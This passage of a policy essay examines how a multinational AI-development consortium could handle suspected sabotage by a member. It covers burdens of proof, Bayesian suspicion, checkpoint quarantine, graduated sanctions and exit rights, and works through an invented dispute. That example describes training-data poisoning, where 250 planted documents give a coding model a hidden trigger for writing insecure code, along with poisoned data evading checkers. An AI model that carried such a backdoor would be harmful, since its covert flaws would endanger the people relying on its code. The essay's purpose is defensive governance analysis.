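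In Carlson's view, a state's refusal to cooperate at all is itself a serious breach, so the Board doesn't need to decide whether the state diverted anything. A state with a good reason to keep inspectors out of a site temporarily, such as a major safety problem, must help find another way to satisfy them.

An AI consortium could not copy the rule unchanged. Inspectors can measure uranium and compare the result with a declaration, but nobody can verify that a model contains no tampering. In the running example, half of all sabotage is invisible to every test. Every member would therefore always be in breach, and the others could act against any member they disliked.

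The rule would work better for things members can count, such as batches of data, saved checkpoints and entries in an access log. A consortium could act if it could not verify that a member's records were complete. An honest member with good records could pass that test, but it could never prove that the model was clean.

States have agreed on much less for cyber operations, which resemble tampering more closely. A group of government experts at the UN concluded in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated". This norm is voluntary and does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who gets to see it.

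| Rule | What it would require in the dispute over the 400 examples | Likely result on the present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel | Inferences, beyond reasonable doubt, that B knew of the bad data | B is not responsible unless earlier warnings come to light |
| Bosnian genocide case | Fully conclusive proof that B's government planted the data | The charge fails, because the labelling tool could explain the errors |
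| Nuclear safeguards | Inability to rule out tampering, after B has had a chance to explain | The members may act |
| UN cyber norm | Some supporting evidence, at no stated level | A can make the charge if it shares the test results |

### Three places to put the burden

The usual rule, which the Court applied in both cases, is that whoever asserts something must prove it. This protects Member B from having to prove a negative. It also makes a strategic accusation less rewarding, even if the consortium doesn't penalize false claims. The rule's weakness is that B holds the best evidence and is better off losing an incriminating log than handing it over.

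Placing the burden on the accused removes that incentive. It also lets the consortium act without waiting for proof that may never come, which may seem prudent when the possible harm is enormous. But even if Member B were innocent and had passed every available test, suspicion of it would still stand at 7.3%. If it had to bring that figure below 5% to stay, it couldn't, and any member could remove a rival by accusing it after an ordinary fault.

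A third possibility is to place the burden of proof on the member that controlled the missing records, because only that member could have kept them safe and it knew in advance that it had to. The rule treats accuser and accused alike. If Member A hosts the shared data centre and the access records for the crucial week have disappeared, A has to explain the loss even if it made the accusation.

Critics of the rule can point out that records also go missing through bad luck. A small state may lack the staff to run a good archive, and an intruder could delete B's logs to incriminate it. A careful saboteur would keep complete records and falsify a few lines, so the rule might punish carelessness more often than sabotage.

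These objections are strong if a missing log means its owner loses the whole case. They are weaker if the owner only has to explain the gap and help fill it from other sources, such as backups or its partners' copies. It seems best to keep the burden of proving sabotage on the accuser and make each party account for the records it kept.

### How much to infer from a missing log or a refusal

Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how much missing logs should raise suspicion. Suppose a saboteur's logs for the crucial week would be missing half the time, and an honest member's 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so a missing log raises suspicion of Member B from 13.6%, its level after the fault, to 61%. If an honest member's logs would be missing 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.5 and suspicion rises only to 28%.

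Either figure would justify keeping the checkpoint in quarantine, but both are far below the 91% needed for expulsion. Complete logs would help B only moderately, lowering suspicion from 13.6% to 7.7% at the 5% loss rate, because half of all saboteurs would have complete logs too.

Refusing to hand over existing records is deliberate, but the motive can be innocent. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for certain naval orders, and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion against Britain beyond what the events themselves suggested. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia would not produce the full text of some documents. The Court did not order it to, partly because Bosnia had so much other evidence. Bosnia suggested that the Court might draw its own conclusions from the refusal, and the Court said only that it had noted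 the suggestion.

An AI consortium might treat a member's refusal to give access the same way if the member had never promised it. If honest members refuse half as often as saboteurs, a refusal raises the probability that a member is a saboteur from 13.6% to 24%. A refusal is weak evidence because a member with military secrets on the same servers has good reason to refuse.

If Member B agreed at the start to supply particular training logs on request, refusing to supply them breaks the agreement whatever B's motive, just as a similar refusal would under nuclear safeguards. The other members may never learn whether B tampered with the data, but they can be almost certain that it withheld the logs, and they can limit its access for that reason without accusing it of sabotage.

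If members are penalized for withholding records, member A could abuse the rule by demanding records it knows member B can't release. The agreement should therefore list the records members must supply, and let B show secret material to an independent investigator instead of to A. The penalty for withholding records should also be smaller than the penalty for sabotage. Otherwise the members could expel B for refusing to supply records when they had far too little evidence to expel it for sabotage.

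### What would settle the choice

The members could measure how often honest partners lose records by requesting randomly chosen ones when nobody is under suspicion. If 2% were missing, a lost log would have a likelihood ratio of 25 in the example above and would raise suspicion to 80%. If 20% were missing, a lost log would be weak evidence of sabotage, and the consortium should spend its money on better archives first.

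They also need to know whether their investigators' estimates are reliable. A 91% standard offers little protection if investigators who say "91%" are right only 70% of the time. Planted faults could test this too, if investigators had to estimate the probability that each fault they examined was deliberate. If the investigators proved overconfident, they would need a stricter standard or a second opinion.

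Finding out how saboteurs behave would be much harder, because nobody can count how many would delete their logs and how many would falsify them. If nearly all would falsify them, a missing log would be no evidence of sabotage, and the duty to keep records would have to be justified by how well records help trace accidents.

A variation on the Bonn experiment could help with the dispute over mild measures by letting players set aside a suspect contribution until they had better information, instead of taking tokens from the person who made it. If wrongly suspected players went on contributing, that would support a low standard for quarantine. If they held back as the wrongly punished players did, the harm from quarantining an innocent member's work would be greater than 1, and the threshold would have to rise above 4.8%.

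## Quarantine, graduated measures and the right to leave with a copy of the model

The members can quarantine a checkpoint that somebody may have tampered with, without first agreeing on whether Member B did it. Quarantine takes the checkpoint out of use and preserves it as evidence. While they wait for the investigators, the members can also restrict B in steps that stop well short of expulsion. Their founding agreement could also give every member the right to leave with a copy of the model. This right and quarantine can work against each other, because quarantine makes it safer for a worried member to stay, while the right to a copy makes it easier to leave.

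### How a quarantine works

Suppose, for illustration, that training lasts 100 days and the computing costs $50 million a day. On day 80, testers find the gap in the model's checks on Member A's grid software, and engineers trace it to data that the model first saw on day 65. The consortium would then:

1. freeze the day-80 checkpoint, so that nobody can train or deploy it, and let investigators work only on a duplicate;
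2. preserve the logs, the code and the training data, including the 400 mislabelled examples;
3. return to the last checkpoint that all the members accept, here the one from day 60;
4. continue training from there without the 400 examples, and hold back the contractor's other data until another member's staff have checked it;
5. set a date to review the decision.

Repeating 20 days of training costs $1 billion, or $250 million for each of the four members. The project also finishes at least 20 days later, which may matter more than the money if a competitor is close behind.

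When the members freeze the checkpoint, each should record its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. The hash lets every member check that nobody has swapped the file, even if only one of them holds it. A hash can't restore a lost file, so a second member should keep an encrypted duplicate. Partners who trust one another can manage with fewer safeguards. In OpenGPT-X, a language-model project of ten German organisations, the grant agreement put one university, TU Dresden, in charge of evaluation and checkpointing, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025).

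Engineers will usually notice a fault before ministers do. For a US government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. A consortium could let any member's engineers freeze a checkpoint for three days. The freeze would then lapse unless another member's staff had reproduced the anomaly. Without that limit, a member with a rival project at home could keep stalling the joint one.

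After 20 days the new run will have passed the point where the old one stopped, which makes the review easier. The frozen checkpoint will then be useful only as evidence, so it can stay out of use whatever the investigators find. But any restrictions on Member B should end on the review date unless the members vote to renew them. Otherwise B could remain shut out for years without anyone having to justify the suspicion.

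### How far back to go

The day-60 checkpoint may also be tainted. The members accept it only because nobody has found a fault in it, and whoever planted bad data on day 65 may have planted something subtler on day 40.

They could go back further, at a price. Suppose that if anyone tampered with the model, there is a 30% chance that some of the tampering came before day 60, and a 10% chance that some came before day 30. Returning to day 30 costs another $1.5 billion and lowers the chance of restarting from a tainted checkpoint by 20 percentage points. If hidden tampering would cost the members $20 billion, the extra step is worthwhile when

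probability of tampering × 0.2 × 20 > 1.5

Going back to day 30 rather than day 60 is therefore justified only if the probability of tampering exceeds 37.5%. In the dispute over the 400 examples it was 57%, so the members should go back to day 30. If it were 13.6%, they should go back only to day 60. Restarting from scratch would remove every tainted checkpoint, but it would not remove a fault in the training code or in data the engineers planned to reuse.

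### A ladder of measures

Quarantining the checkpoint doesn't settle what to do about Member B. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, examines a related problem by comparing irrigation canals, pastures and forests that local people had shared for generations without a single owner. Where these arrangements lasted, rule-breakers usually faced graduated sanctions, meaning a small penalty at first and heavier ones for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone on the common land out of season might demand some sake, while the heaviest punishment was banishment.

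Ostrom thought that small penalties worked partly by showing offenders that others were watching, and showing everyone else that they weren't the only ones keeping the rules. A heavy fine for a single lapse could alienate someone who had broken the rules only because of a bad year.

Her villagers had two advantages over a consortium. They could often see who had taken water out of turn, and one theft did limited damage. A saboteur who needs to succeed only once has little to fear from penalties that begin with a warning. The early measures should therefore protect the model as well as put pressure on the suspected member, and the other members should be able to skip steps when they can prove a serious offence.

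In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues propose a ladder for a European AI laboratory. It runs from temporary suspension of voting rights, through restricted access to sensitive technology, to expulsion for serious breaches such as passing on technology without permission. For a dispute about tampering, it would be better to restrict access before votes, because Member B could still alter the model after losing its vote. One possible version is:

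| Step | What would justify it | What changes for Member B | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | An anomaly in B's contribution that another member can reproduce | Another member's staff check every batch of data B supplies | On the review date, unless the members renew it |
| Restricted access | Missing records that B can't explain, or a second anomaly | B can supply data but can't change code or copy weights | When B fills the gap from backups, or on the review date |
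| Loss of vote | Refusal to hand over records that B had promised | B has no say in security decisions | When B hands them over |
| Suspension | A finding that B's staff interfered on purpose | B's staff leave, but B keeps its place and its investment | When B removes those responsible and accepts new checks |
| Expulsion | Proof that B's government was behind the sabotage | B loses its membership | Only if the members readmit it |

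The two lowest steps don't require a judgment about B's motives. Honest members will sometimes have to accept these steps, so it would help if every member had already gone through a period of extra monitoring as a routine exercise.

Members can also respond by withholding money. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that states in a joint AI laboratory could raise their investments in small reciprocal steps, and withhold the next increase if they had doubts about safety or security. Large investments would also make it less likely that a member was hiding a similar project at home. But a member that stops paying hurts all its partners, including those it trusts, so this works better as a last resort before leaving than as a response to a single fault.

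### What software forks show

If none of this reassures Member A, it may want to fork the project and go on alone. The term "fork" comes from open-source software, whose licences let anyone copy the code and develop it independently.

A fork, a separate version started from a copy of a project's code, can repair the project or divide it permanently. In 1997 programmers frustrated with the slow development of GCC, a widely used compiler, started their own version, called EGCS. It did so well that in 1999 the Free Software Foundation, which was responsible for GCC, adopted it as the official version. In 2010 volunteers who distrusted Oracle's plans for the OpenOffice programs took the code and founded LibreOffice, and the two projects never reunited. The possibility of a fork also gives a project's leaders a reason to listen to their contributors, since they could lose them.

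The comparison is weaker for AI models. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers can read a copied program and remove a suspicious line. Engineers also have no way to combine two models after months of separate training that is as reliable as merging two versions of a program piece by piece, as the GCC developers did. Finishing a model takes so many chips that an equal right to a copy would help the members that host data centres much more than the others.

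### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Voice is more effective when the organisation's leaders know that people who complain might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most may go without complaining. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, where the customers who switched to lorries were those who would otherwise have fought hardest for better trains.

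Both effects would appear in a consortium. Staying with an honest partner is worth $3 billion more to Member A than leaving with nothing. Without a copy, A might give in to any demand that cost it less than $3 billion, such as paying a larger share of the bill. With a copy worth $2 billion, it would refuse anything that cost more than $1 billion. But the member most able to run a fork is also likely to have the best engineers, so if it left first, the others would lose the people most likely to find tampering.

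Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows how much bargaining can depend on the ability to leave. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments in the early 1960s considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States about 60% of the votes and ruled out separate regional systems. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and set out a procedure for separate systems.

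Europe's improving technology helps explain the change, but the United States had also promised from the start to renegotiate. The result was a limited form of exit, in which members could build their own satellites without giving up the shared ones. They already had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until 2001, though by then it was competing with domestic and regional systems.

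### Why a member would want its own copy

The strongest reason to want a copy of the model is the fear of losing access. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, a leading American model, over a domestic cybersecurity concern. Allied countries lost access too, although the decision wasn't aimed at them. Uppsala University (2026) similarly complains that Europe can use the strongest AI tools for cybersecurity only as long as a foreign government allows it.

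A joint project wouldn't remove that danger if one member hosted all the machines. That member could cut the others off after they had paid for the model, by which time their ministries might depend on it. In July 2026, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related case for releasing weights. As Ergocun (2026) reports in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, they argued that relying only on closed models creates dangerous single points of failure, though they acknowledged that open weights also carry risks. The dependence is real even though several of these companies would profit from wider use of open models.

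Copies also make a break-up less wasteful. In the 615 projects that Member A quit in the earlier example, the honest members gave up $3,420 billion to avoid losses of $2,115 billion. If each member left with a sound copy worth $2 billion, ending an honest project would cost each of them $1 billion instead of $3 billion. They would give up $1,140 billion to avoid losses of $2,205 billion, leaving them better off overall.

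A right to leave with a copy of the model for any reason would also remove one motive for strategic accusations. If members may take a copy only after a partner has broken the rules, a member that wants to leave has an incentive to accuse a partner.

### What the proposals say about custody and withdrawal

A right to fork is of little use to a member that can't get the weights, while a member with working weights on its own territory can fork even if the treaty forbids it. Plans for joint AI projects differ widely on who would hold the weights.

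Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project to build AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among nine founding members, at least six of which would have to act together to unlock the model. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States, which would have 52% of the votes, from seizing the finished system. They would also stop a small member from leaving with a usable copy.

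The draft treaty attached to that plan makes the organisation the owner of the models and contains no withdrawal clause. A country that left and trained a very large model without permission would be shut out of trade in AI. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong, so the missing clause may be an oversight. But under these terms, Member A could not take anything useful with it if it left, and would find it hard to start again.

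Belfield considers two arrangements for his allied project. Members could query a model that the project runs, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed body in each country, which could then adapt them. Petropoulos and colleagues would base access on how dangerous each model is. Their proposed laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines. They also point to the original CERN, whose members commit to funding it for at least seven years before they can, in theory, withdraw. That is a long time in AI, and under the same rule a member that distrusted a partner in the second year would have to keep funding the project for five more.

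Other plans build something like a fork into the project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle-sized economies share the costly first stage of training and then adapt the result separately. AI Alliance (2026) describes Project Tapestry, a consortium with participants from India, France, Vietnam and elsewhere. Each participant would keep control of its own data, deployment and the models it derives from the joint work.

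| Who holds the model | What a departing member could take | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The project runs it and members send questions | Nothing | Belfield; Petropoulos and colleagues, for the most dangerous models |
| Founders hold encrypted parts | Nothing usable without the others' consent | Forethought |
| A licensed body in each country holds the weights | A working copy | Belfield |
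| Each participant has its own derived model | Its own version | AI Alliance |

### The risks of more copies

Every extra copy gives thieves another target. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, there would be an 18.5% chance that someone stole at least one of four copies, and one theft would expose all the members. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey, asked experts about a proposal that laboratories track all copies of the weights of powerful models. A state that has just left the project is unlikely to let its former partners keep checking on its copy.

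A fork can also carry the tampering with it. If Member A left with the day-80 checkpoint, it would also take the gap in its own grid checks and any other faults nobody had found. It would then have to search for those faults without its partners' engineers or Member B's records. Shared early training has the same weakness, because a hidden fault in the common model could pass into every version the members build from it.

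A saboteur would benefit most from the right to leave with a copy. Member B could save a sound checkpoint, plant a fault, and then leave with the checkpoint while the others kept the damaged model. Suspending this right for any member under investigation would guard against that, but an accusation would then trap an innocent rival. The members could instead lodge the accused member's copy with the investigator, to be released on a fixed date unless the investigator had found sabotage.

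The agreement could reduce several of these risks by limiting departing members to an accepted checkpoint that is, say, six months old. This copy would still have some value as insurance, but members would gain less by leaving to get it. An older checkpoint may be no freer of sabotage than a recent one, so the departing member would need to test it before relying on it.

### The effect on Member A's decision

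Member A stood to gain $3 billion (*B*) by staying with an honest partner and to lose $47 billion (*L*) by staying with a saboteur. Its leaving threshold, *B*/(*B* + *L*), was therefore 6%.

A copy worth 2 makes leaving better by 2 whether or not the partner is honest, so *B* falls to 1, *L* rises to 49 and the threshold drops to 1/50, or 2%. Quarantine raises the threshold instead. If most of the harm would have come from using the suspect checkpoint, and quarantine therefore cuts *L* from 47 to 10, the threshold rises to 3/13, or 23%. With both the copy and quarantine, *B* is 1 and *L* is 12, so the threshold is 1/13, or 7.7%.

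| What A can take when it leaves | No quarantine | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 23% |
| An older copy worth $1 billion | 4% | 15.4% |
| A current copy worth $2 billion | 2% | 7.7% |

After the clean tests, A's residual suspicion was 7.3%. It therefore stays in every case with quarantine and leaves in every case without it.

The right to leave with a copy could break up the project even if nothing went wrong. Member A joined with a 5% suspicion of its partner. Without quarantine, a copy worth just over $500 million would lower its threshold for leaving below 5%. An unfinished model usually becomes more valuable as training continues, so Member A could leave an innocent Member B because the work was going well.

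### How fragile the result is

With quarantine and a current copy, Member A stays by a very small margin. On average, staying is worth only about $49 million more to it than leaving, although it could lose $12 billion if its partner is a saboteur. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the decision:

- If quarantine cuts *L* to 11 instead of 10, the threshold is 7.1% and A leaves.
- If the copy is worth 2.1 instead of 2, the threshold is 6.9% and A leaves.
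- If A had started with a 6% suspicion instead of 5%, its residual suspicion would be 8.7% and it would leave.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of quarantine. If A has to pay its $250 million share of the repeated training only when it stays, the threshold falls to 5.8% and A leaves. If A's fork would also have to restart from the same earlier checkpoint, at the same cost to A, the costs cancel out and the threshold remains at 7.7%.

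Another assumption is that the copy is worth the same whether or not Member B is a saboteur. If tampering would make it worthless, the threshold rises from 7.7% to 1/11, or 9.1%, and A has a better reason to stay. But if A believes its copy would be safe, it will still use the 7.7% threshold when deciding whether to leave.

With an older copy worth $1 billion, the threshold is 15.4%, about twice A's residual suspicion, so the result no longer depends on a small margin. A would stay even if it had to pay its share of the quarantine. On these figures, the best arrangement is quarantine plus a right to leave with an older checkpoint that all the members have accepted.

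That conclusion depends mostly on how much harm quarantine prevents, which the members could estimate with a drill. They could plant a harmless hidden behaviour early in a small training run and a visible fault later, then ask engineers who had not been told about either to choose a checkpoint to restart from. If the engineers often chose one that still contained the hidden behaviour, quarantine would prevent much less harm than the 37 of 47 assumed here.

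The value of a copy is easier to measure, because governments can compare older models with current ones on the work they need done. It also depends on how good the free alternatives are. In late 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimated that some open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain capabilities. If a joint model had a similarly short lead, a departing member's copy would soon be worth little more than an open model it could download. If open models fell further behind, as the initiative expected once governments began to restrict dangerous releases, the copy would keep its value for longer and members would be more tempted to leave.

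## One tampering dispute worked through from alarm to outcome

Suppose three states, A, B and C, are training an AI model together. This example is invented, including its dates, events and probabilities. A's agencies already use the model to write software. In late February, A's testers notice that 27% of the code the model writes for those agencies has a serious security flaw, compared with 19% for other customers. A accuses B, which supplied much of the training data, of tampering. C doesn't know whom to believe.

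The figures are close to those CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek's model, and CrowdStrike thought that pattern was unlikely to come from deliberate training. But a saboteur could aim for the same pattern. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that adds subtle bugs only when it detects signs of American software, and adds so few that they pass for ordinary mistakes.

A and C have the same stakes as Member A had earlier. Their agreement combines quarantine with a right to leave and take an older copy of the model, so each does better by leaving once its suspicion of B passes 15.4%. When they joined, A's suspicion was 5% and C's was 3%.

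### The timetable

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Confidential filing | A gives the investigator its test results and a sealed assessment by its own experts. Engineers freeze the checkpoint and copy every member's logs. |
| 4 March | Automatic quarantine | C's engineers have reproduced the gap, so the freeze becomes a quarantine without a vote. |
| 4 March to 3 April | Technical fact-finding | The investigator's staff look for the cause but name nobody. |
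| 6 April to 8 May | Attribution | Five panellists, none of them nationals of A or B, hear evidence and send both states a draft. |
| 22 May | B's answer | B replies, and may show secret records to the panel alone. |
| 5 June | Decision | The panel reports, and the measure that the agreement sets for its finding takes effect. |
| 5 December | Review | Restrictions on B end unless the panel renews them. |

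This is fast for a dispute between states. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a complainant must usually allow 60 days for consultations before it can ask for a panel (University of Oslo). The panel should then report within six months, or nine at most (Cato Institute, 2019). The consortium's panel borrows one WTO practice by letting both sides comment on a draft.

A's filing has to include at least 1,000 different programming tasks, each submitted once for one of its agencies and once for an ordinary customer. With 250 tasks, luck alone would produce a gap this wide about 3% of the time, and an accuser that tried enough descriptions would probably find such a gap. With 1,000, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. The filing needs the ordinary customer as a baseline because that customer's code can have flaws too. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's model for a website for Uyghurs, the model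 left the administrator's pages open to anyone. Its code for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

The agreement sets the measures in advance because a vote without A and B would leave C to decide alone.

C has the same evidence in all four runs until 3 April. Once C's engineers reproduce the gap, A's suspicion of B is 13.6% and C's is 8.5%. Both are below the break-even point of 15.4%, so staying is worth about $230 million more to A than leaving, and about $900 million more to C.

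### First run: B did it

B's intelligence service has slipped 250 documents into the training data. The documents pair the names of A's agencies with unsafe code. That many may be enough to plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents planted one in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

In March only B's government knows this. By 3 April the fact-finders have traced the gap to the documents and told all three members that one of B's employees overrode a warning from the data filter. Two weeks later the panel finds a message in which an intelligence officer asks for the override. B says somebody forged it, but the mail server's records support its authenticity.

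Suppose the override is eight times as likely if B's government is guilty as if it is innocent, and the message ten times as likely. If the two are independent, together they raise the probability of guilt from 13.6% to 93%, just above the 91% needed for expulsion. If B stayed, A would be about $10 billion better off leaving. With B gone, A and C can both carry on. B would have done best to leave in early March, but the investigator already held B's copy of the model, so B would have left with nothing.

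Without the message, the probability would have been 56%, and B would have kept its membership. If the panel had considered all the evidence, including the message, but started from C's 3% instead of A's 5%, the probability would have reached only 88%. The founders therefore need to agree on the panel's starting probability.

### Second run: a training fault

Engineers from all three states had trained the model to refuse to help with attacks on governments. Most of their examples named A's agencies, so the model learned to treat those names as a warning sign and wrote worse code whenever they appeared. CrowdStrike suggested a similar explanation for DeepSeek's model.

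Nobody knows this in March. B's ministers know they ordered nothing, but they can't vouch for every agency. The fact-finders discover the gap opened during the refusal training. When they repeat that stage with B's agencies in the examples instead of A's, the gap moves to B, so ordinary training is enough to produce it.

If this result is a tenth as likely when B is guilty as when B is innocent, A's suspicion falls to 1.6% and C's to 0.9%. The panel closes the case in its first week without asking B to respond, and the engineers replace the faulty examples. Staying is now worth $1.8 billion more to A than leaving, and B and C would also lose by leaving.

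A could still object that somebody chose the lopsided examples on purpose. The experiment can't rule that out, so the panel should check who chose them before it closes the case.

### Third run: A knows the claim is false

On 20 February, A's engineers reported that the gap came from old government code that A itself had supplied. But B's companies are about to win the contract for the next data centre, and A's ministers want it to go to A's own companies, so they accuse B and leave the engineers' report out of the sealed assessment. B knows it is innocent but can't prove it. C knows only that the gap is real, so the required minimum of evidence doesn't stop the accusation.

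Quarantine could give A the delay it wants, so the members restart training from an earlier checkpoint and hold the contract vote on schedule. This limits A's gain to, say, $100 million. On 3 April the fact-finders trace the gap to A's files. One of A's engineers then gives the panel the February report, and the panel finds that A acted in bad faith.

A has to pay a fine. The threat of a fine didn't deter its ministers, who must have thought exposure unlikely. The consortium can't charge more than $2 billion, because that is all A gains by staying with honest partners instead of leaving with an older copy. B and C would each lose the same $2 billion by leaving, but they might still leave if they expected A to try again.

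If the engineer had kept quiet, the panel would have cleared B and treated A's accusation as an honest mistake, without penalty.

### Fourth run: the evidence never settles the matter

The fact-finders narrow the start of the gap to one week in February, when data from both B and C went into the model. They find no bad documents, but this is only mildly reassuring because Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack whose poisoned data got past an AI checker that knew exactly how the attack worked.

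The engineers repeat the week's training twice. The gap appears at half its size in the first rerun and not at all in the second. Training is hard to repeat exactly, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Three days of access logs from B's filtering server are also missing. B blames a failed disk and gives the disk to the panel, whose experts can't tell whether it wore out or someone deliberately damaged it.

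Suppose saboteurs would be missing such a log half the time, and honest members 20% of the time.

| Date | What the members learn | A's suspicion of B | C's suspicion of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | Nothing yet | 5% | 3% |
| 4 March | The gap is real | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| 3 April | The tests find no tampering | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| 8 May | B can't replace the missing log | 16.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 June | The panel can't establish the cause | 16.5% | 10.4% |

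B's ministers deny everything, as they would whether or not B was guilty. C knows that it didn't tamper with its own data, but A and B have only its word for that.

On 5 June the panel reports that the matter is unresolved. In 1,000 disputes with this evidence, B would be guilty in about 165, so expelling B every time would punish an innocent partner in about 835. But A's suspicion is now above 15.4%, and A would be about $140 million better off leaving than staying. C would still be about $650 million better off staying.

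The members can keep A in the project by adding safeguards that make sabotage less harmful. A will stay if the safeguards cut its possible loss from $11 billion to about $10 billion. If B is innocent, it would lose $2 billion by leaving, so it should accept safeguards that cost it less than that. Many measures would meet both conditions. Keeping A would be much harder if it had joined with a suspicion of 10%, because its suspicion would now be 29% and the safeguards would have to cut its possible loss below $4.8 billion.

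#### What an unresolved finding should trigger

Investigators can recommend useful changes without knowing what caused an incident. In July 2018, a Malaysian-led team reported that it could not determine why Flight MH370 had disappeared four years earlier. It could not rule out technical failure or third-party intervention (Malay Mail, 2018). The team still made 16 recommendations, including better aircraft tracking and emergency locators (AirlineRatings, *MH370 report does not rule out "unlawful interference"*).

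The consortium can do the same:

- The suspect checkpoint stays out of use, and the investigator keeps it as evidence.
- The members share the cost of checking code that the model has already written for A's agencies.
- Staff from another member check all new training data, including A's and C's.
- B can't change the model's code or copy its weights until it recovers the log, or until 5 December. This is the agreed measure for a missing record.
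- The investigator releases B's older copy of the model.
- The panel publishes its probabilities and any dissent to the members, with a list of the evidence that would reopen the case.

The panel should also say which parts of the dispute it has settled. In October 1904 Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats they mistook for Japanese torpedo boats, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. An international commission found that there had been no torpedo boat among the trawlers and held the Russian admiral responsible, but most of its members could not decide what his ships had been firing at. The Spectator called the findings "a diplomatic adjustment rather than a legal decision". The consortium's panel may also be drawn towards a compromise, but it should resist because its finding determines what happens to B.

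#### What it should not trigger

B should not lose its membership, its vote or any deposit because of an unresolved finding, and A should face no penalty for a charge it made in good faith. Neither state should be able to present the finding as a verdict.

The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. A naval court blamed a mine but could not obtain evidence "fixing the responsibility" on anyone, according to its report, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. On 11 April President McKinley told Congress that the loss of the ship, "by whatever exterior cause", proved that conditions in Cuba were intolerable. As Milestone Documents' *William McKinley* points out, he did not accuse Spain of causing the explosion, but argued that Spain could not keep an American ship safe there. The United States blockaded Cuba eleven days later.

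McKinley had other reasons for intervening, and a peaceful settlement was probably out of reach by then. Even the mine explanation is now doubtful, since a US Navy history page says the ship's physical state makes it "effectively impossible".

A could use the same reasoning to demand B's expulsion because B can't guarantee that its data is clean, although no other member can either.

A's 16.5% already includes the gap and the missing log, so if another fault appears, A can start from 16.5% but can't also cite this dispute as new evidence.

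#### The review in December

Suppose that in October engineers find the same gap in a model trained without B's data. If that finding is half as likely if B sabotaged the first model as if B did not, A's suspicion falls to 9%, and A will stay in the project even without the new safeguards.

If nothing new turns up, the restrictions on B end but A's suspicion stays at 16.5%. A would then leave in December for the same reason as in June. The project should therefore rely on the checks on everyone's data to keep A in, because they punish nobody and need no end date.

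This process can fail in other ways. If B is guilty, it has learned from the fact-finders' report which tests its method can pass. A's ministers may also leak the charge because they can't explain to voters why they are still working with B.

### If one side captures the panel

Members can keep nationals of A and B off the panel, but this doesn't guarantee independence. A WTO rule, quoted in the New York City Bar Association's *Composition of WTO* (2023), bars citizens of the disputing states, and of other states with a substantial interest that have joined the case, unless the parties agree otherwise. In this consortium such a rule would probably exclude C's nationals too, so every panellist would be an outsider, and outsiders can also have ties to a government. Stewart (2020) writes that WTO members had rarely challenged the conduct of appeal judges before a dispute over Canadian paper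 led to such an allegation.

Suppose the members draw five panellists by lot from a list of 12 that they approved before training began. Three people on the list secretly favour A, and three favour B. A's friends would have a majority on 4.5% of panels. The members could stop that majority from ruling against an innocent B on its own by requiring four votes out of five for any finding against B. But then two of B's friends could block a finding, and at least two would sit on 36% of panels. A guilty B would therefore have a good chance of avoiding a finding, which would turn the first run into the fourth.

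A state that loses will probably claim anyway that the other side controlled the investigation. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine joined the criminal investigation, whose members made decisions by consensus. In a Russian statement, *On the anniversary of the crash of flight MH17*, Buyakevich (2024) complained that this gave Ukraine a veto. Russia had its own reasons to discredit the investigators, so the complaint is little evidence that they were wrong. But the same complaint would be much harder to answer if the consortium let A or B block a finding.

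### If a member leaves before the end

In 2022 the Netherlands and Australia also brought a case over MH17 to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Russia stopped taking part in June 2024, alleging bias, according to TASS. The Council continued without it and ruled against Russia in May 2025. ICAO said this was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between states. Russia refused to recognise the ruling but appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. According to the American Society of International Law, it challenged the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution, among other things.

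The consortium's panel could also finish without B, using the logs that engineers copied on 1 March, but it would lose B's witnesses and any records the engineers had missed. The panel should not treat B's departure as a confession, because an innocent state may leave a panel it distrusts. If saboteurs leave three times as often as honest members, B's departure in March would raise A's suspicion from 13.6% to only 32%.

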